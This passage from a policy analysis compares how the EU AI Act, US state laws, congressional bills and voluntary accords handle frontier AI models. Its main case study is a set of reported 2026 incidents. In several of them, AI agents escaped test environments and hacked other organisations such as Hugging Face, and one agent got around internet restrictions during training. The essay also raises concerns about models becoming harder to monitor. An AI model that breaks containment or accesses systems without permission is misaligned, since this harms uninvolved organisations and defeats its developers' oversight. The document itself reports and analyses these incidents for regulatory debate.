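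The requests came in two sets, according to Mondaq. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

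A request for information sets a deadline and warns the company that it can be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers, but it is not an accusation of breaking the law. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't rely only on what providers tell it.

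The next requests concerned the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, the Commission demanded information from both companies, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

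On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

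In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced any fines under the rules for models or ordered any provider to withdraw a model.

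### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company whose unreleased model attacks somebody's server during testing can argue that the Act did not yet apply.

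The Commission's first reply is that providers have to manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, which under the code explicitly includes development before release. Its second is that a model can count as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

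These replies are convincing if the model was already on sale in some form, because its provider had duties for it when the test went wrong. They are weaker for a model that existed only in the laboratory. If the Commission loses on this point, the Act will have a gap that hardly anyone discussed in 2023, when both sides assumed harm would begin after a company released a model.

### The code and developers' conduct

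OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code about a year before the incidents. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, yet it did not prevent agents from breaking out and attacking other companies. Signing the code clearly does not prove that a company has its models under control. The incidents alone do not show that the code failed, however, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

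The code's effect is easiest to see in incident reporting. The two companies sent reports to the AI Office, which had no such right to information before August 2025. But the reports were incomplete, and Virkkunen thought this was partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. A five-day reporting deadline is of little use if a company takes weeks to notice an incident.

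The second set of requests in August is better evidence of the value of penalties. A year after the duty took effect, more than 30 companies had not published a detailed summary of their training data, although Stanford CRFM had expected the summary to be fairly cheap to produce. The AI Office could not impose fines during that year. This supports the critics of November 2023, who doubted that companies would comply with rules without sanctions, and shows that even a legal duty achieves little without enforcement.

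Nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can easily tell whether the code has improved safety tests. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where needed to deal with systemic risks. Many also had safety frameworks before the code existed. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

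### If foundation models had been exempt

The table shows which rules would have applied to a company like OpenAI if the EU had accepted the joint paper of November 2023 and later passed the same Omnibus.

| Rules | Apply from | Act as adopted | With an exemption for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025, new bans from December 2026 | The company's products | The same |
| Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 | General-purpose models, with exceptions for open source | A model card, possibly voluntary |
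| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025 | Models with systemic risk | A code of conduct without sanctions at first |
| Commission's powers to demand information about models, test them and impose fines | August 2026 | Model providers | None |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI, marking generated content | August 2026 | The company's products | The same |
| High-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk products it sells | The same |

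A company that sold only access to a model would have had almost no binding duties under the Act before the end of 2027, except perhaps to publish a model card. If it also offered a chatbot, it would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine and mark generated content. Data protection and copyright law would have applied either way.

The software firm would have received documentation about the model only if it could negotiate this with OpenAI. Its own duties would also have been postponed to December 2027. So for much of 2025 to 2027, the Act would not have required either company to check whether the model treats women and men differently.

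An exemption would also have made a difference in the summer of 2026. The agents broke out during the companies' own tests, so there was no product, downstream company or high-risk use to regulate. Victims could still have sued and the police could have investigated the hacks, but the AI Office would have had no legal basis for asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and secure their models. Only two years after entering into force, the Act would not have covered one of the most serious AI incidents so far, which is good evidence for the obsolescence argument.

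The gap would have been smaller if the Omnibus had not delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Nobody in 2023 could have known about this delay. It doesn't affect the point about the hacks, because those rules would not have covered them even if they had applied earlier.

The comparison assumes that lawmakers would have left the exemption unchanged. The joint paper allowed for sanctions later, and the incidents would have created strong pressure to add them. The Omnibus took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to entry into force, which weakens the premise that EU law is slow to change. But most of the Omnibus moved dates and simplified procedures, which is easier than writing new duties. The code of practice alone took more than nine months, even though its drafters could start from a finished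 law.

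## The United States and international talks, 2024 to 2026: voluntary commitments or law

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are American companies, but as of early December 2026 the United States has no federal law on foundation models. American lawmakers have argued over much the same question as the Europeans did in 2023. The dispute began in California and moved to Washington when Republicans tried to stop the states from making their own AI laws.

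### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The EU's compute threshold is one tenth as high and has no cost condition. A company that fine-tuned a covered model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. The software firm in the recruitment example would have had no duties under the bill. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters promised "little or no new duties" for all companies that build applications.

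The bill covered only "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harm of similar severity. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it probably would not have covered Mistral 7B's bomb instructions. It probably would not have covered a recruitment tool that ranks women too low either.

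Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It had to publish the protocol with any secrets removed and send a copy to California's attorney general. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

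SB 1047 was therefore narrower than the EU's rules in the companies and harms it covered, but stricter in some ways. For example, the AI Act itself does not require outside audits.

Bengio defended the bill in August 2024 in an article for Fortune. He was replying to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who had argued that it would harm American AI. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, called it a "bare minimum". Its requirements, he wrote, closely matched promises that leading companies had already made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Turning those promises into law would stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. He would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked. (Wiener's office helped to arrange the article, according to a note beneath it.)

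He praised the bill for relying on developers' own risk assessments, but also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". The yearly audit only partly reconciles these statements, because the auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed the bill's requirements, not whether the model was safe.

Bengio, who said he had been a lifelong supporter of openness, also discussed open-source models. He pointed to an openly released model that people were using to make child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies a developer controlled, so developers could still have published a model's parameters, but they would have had to assess the risks first.

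### The veto

The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it, according to CBS News. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, warned in September of a "chilling effect on the industry" and vetoed the bill on the 29th.

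One of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 closely resembles the case France, Germany and Italy had made for regulating uses instead of the technology. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment, involves critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

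This criticism fits a law that regulates every use of a large model, but SB 1047 required only the developer to test a covered model for critical harm. A company that used the model to write birthday poems had no duties under the bill, and the cost of the developer's tests did not depend on how many customers used the model that way.

Newsom's other main objection was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a good argument for covering more models or finding a better criterion than size, but a weak one for regulating only uses. Rules on uses work by supervising organisations such as hospitals and employers, and no such organisation is involved when someone uses a small model to help make a biological weapon.

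Newsom also disagreed with the three European governments about enforcement. They had proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, whereas he wanted safety protocols and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington. So although he vetoed these model rules, he did not endorse an exemption.

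### What the state laws require

In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, also by Wiener. It left out the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk. Other states followed with laws that also apply to the developer, whatever customers use the model for:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.
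- New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Illinois goes further on checks. It will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

These laws are closer to the EU's rules than to the 2023 proposal for self-regulation, because a company that breaks them can be fined. But a developer still writes most of its own safety framework. A fine of $1 million is also very small for a company with billions in revenue.

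Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed similar duties in a 2026 bill, which passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

### An exemption by another route

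A federal law can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use it to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In November, Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported, but that attempt also failed.

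President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is correct, but lawsuits and the loss of federal money can still pressure states.

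In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lennett (2026) explains in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the administration opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. It wanted existing authorities to oversee AI applications in their own sectors and industry to lead on standards.

Critics feared that such plans would remove the state rules without replacing them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the November 2025 attempt would take away the states' authority over safety "without putting any federal guardrails in place". For a model developer, the result would have been much like the exemption proposed in Europe. The three European governments wanted to keep binding duties for models out of a law still under negotiation, while the American moratorium would have suspended laws the states had already passed.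 The moratorium would also have blocked state rules on uses of AI, whereas the European governments wanted their law to regulate uses.

The criticism is less convincing against the draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in the House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. States would have kept their power over the use of AI, but for three years they could not have regulated how companies develop models. The draft would have replaced those state rules with binding federal duties for the largest developers (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

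Many critics still opposed it, including Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed their letter, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress wrote weak duties, no state could strengthen them during those three years.

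The safety rules were later moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would instead override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. This approach, called floor pre-emption, would address most of the complaint about an exemption, but the full text is not yet public.

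### The case for one national rulebook

At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, gave online safety laws as an example of laws that truly conflict. Some require companies to verify a user's age but also restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he also worried about states defining AI products differently. He said this would be especially costly for small businesses and that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

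CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. These figures cover all kinds of AI laws, so they are weak evidence of what safety rules for the largest models would cost.

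Those rules don't conflict the way the ones in Schruers' example do. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. The concern about small businesses also hardly applies, because the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A better argument for national rules on models is that a company can change its recruitment software for each state, but training a separate model for each state would make no sense. The state with the strictest rules on training can therefore set them for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say. This argument supports a federal law on model development, but not removing state laws before such a law exists. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, proposed at the debate that Congress match the states' strongest protections.

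### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of other platforms. METR, a research organisation, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had gone beyond its test environment. In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported, and the company paused most work with its most capable models.

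The victims had not bought or used the models that attacked them, so a law that regulated only the uses of AI would not have covered these attacks. The three European governments argued in 2023 that AI's risks lie in its applications, and these cases are strong evidence against that claim.

However, the incidents also raise doubts about how much the existing rules for models achieve. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had duties under the EU's AI Act, and California's law had been in force since January. California's law mostly requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, and a company can do all of this and still build a test environment that leaks. The EU's duties on risk and security go further, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents therefore show that these duties were not enough,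 but they do not show how well the duties would work with enforcement.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Reporting duties would work only if the law also required companies to monitor their models during tests.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack either. The developer would have had to assess the model before release, but not before using it for training or reasonable evaluation. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to report the incident if the model's behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, though lawyers could argue about whether an attack on a software company meets that standard.

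### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the two names refer to the same document, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* makes clear. The companies promised four layers of control:

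1. They monitor their models during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

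The accord's terms are stricter than those of the European proposal of November 2023, which relied mainly on model cards written by developers. The accord covers training as well as deployment and adds outside auditors. But the European plan would have given the public more information, because developers would have had to publish the cards and an authority would have made suspected breaches public. Under the accord, the auditors report to the company's board.

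The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. President Macron organised it, three years after France opposed binding rules for models. The Canadian government's list of signatories, as given in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), includes six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News also names Japan. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded.

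The companies agreed to allow some independent tests, disclose risks, warn others of serious incidents and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The signatories also plan to publish a collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make models easier to compare. That could help downstream companies, which often have little more than the provider's own description of a model to rely on. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit reported. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

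Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text. But he thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because earlier voluntary standards had not worked.

### The bills in Congress

The table compares the two agreements with the June draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| | Duties | Checks | Consequences of a breach |
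|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Monitor models, control access to other systems, fix problems | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None in law |
| Paris call | Disclose risks, share warnings, be able to shut systems down | Some independent tests | None specified |
| June draft | Publish a safety plan, and risk assessments before each release | Licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
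| FRONTIER Act | Publish information on models, plan for severe risks, report incidents | Independent verification organisations | Government can suspend or restrict a model in an emergency |

The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

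Because the June draft's penalties accrue daily, a developer that broke its rules for 300 days could owe $300 million for a single violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, this is 3%, the same share as the EU's maximum fine. California's law caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, or 0.01% of the same revenue.

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is the provision most relevant to the incidents of 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would therefore cover models still in the laboratory, while it is unclear whether the EU's Act applies to them. However, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet the high threshold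 for using it.

Other bills go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help to build new models.

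The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Companies that now ask for rules

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent outsiders to test these models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares this body to the Federal Aviation Administration and wants it to be able to block a release. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

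This is a large change for Google and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. They now ask for stricter testing than that bill would have required, since it let developers run their own tests before release.

Their proposals also serve their interests. A single national body could free them from separate state laws, and certification could be harder for a small competitor to afford. But the same companies could have quietly relied on a president who wants them to police themselves. Bengio said of Amodei's later call to slow down advanced AI development that a slowdown would "cost them financially", according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). Whatever their motives, the developers' position makes it harder to argue that binding rules for the largest models are unworkable. It doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, and a company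 can support regulation in general while opposing every particular bill.

### Bengio's proposals on insurance and containment

Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. The idea is that insurers who would have to pay for the damage have good reason to examine models closely and charge careless developers more.

Suppose an insurer estimates that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and the premium would have to be at least that high. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $2 million. The developer could then save about $8 million a year, so any safeguards that cost less would pay for themselves. No authority would have to decide which safeguards are appropriate. (These numbers are invented.)

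Insurance against catastrophes caused by AI is hard to price because nobody knows how likely they are. Car insurers set prices from millions of past accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. A very large disaster could also bankrupt the insurer. The United States requires nuclear power plants to carry insurance but limits how much the industry has to pay after an accident, which leaves part of the risk with the public. Insurance also only works if the developer is liable. Two of the bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers.

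On 13 October 2026 Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 other members of the scientific community published an open letter about the summer's incidents. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that they want an international body to standardise how companies contain their models during tests. Companies would report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. Shortly before, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a similar international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports.

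Most of the rules proposed since 2023 concentrate on what a developer has to do before release, and the letter addresses that gap. Public reports would also let companies learn from each other's mistakes, which confidential reports to a single authority would not. The delay before publication gives companies time to fix a weakness before others can exploit it. The main obstacle is membership, because the body would learn little about American or Chinese models if developers there did not have to report to it.

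Bengio has an interest in this field too. LawZero is developing a system to detect deceptive or harmful behaviour by AI agents, and Canada and Germany have announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding for it. Stricter safety rules could increase demand for such a system.
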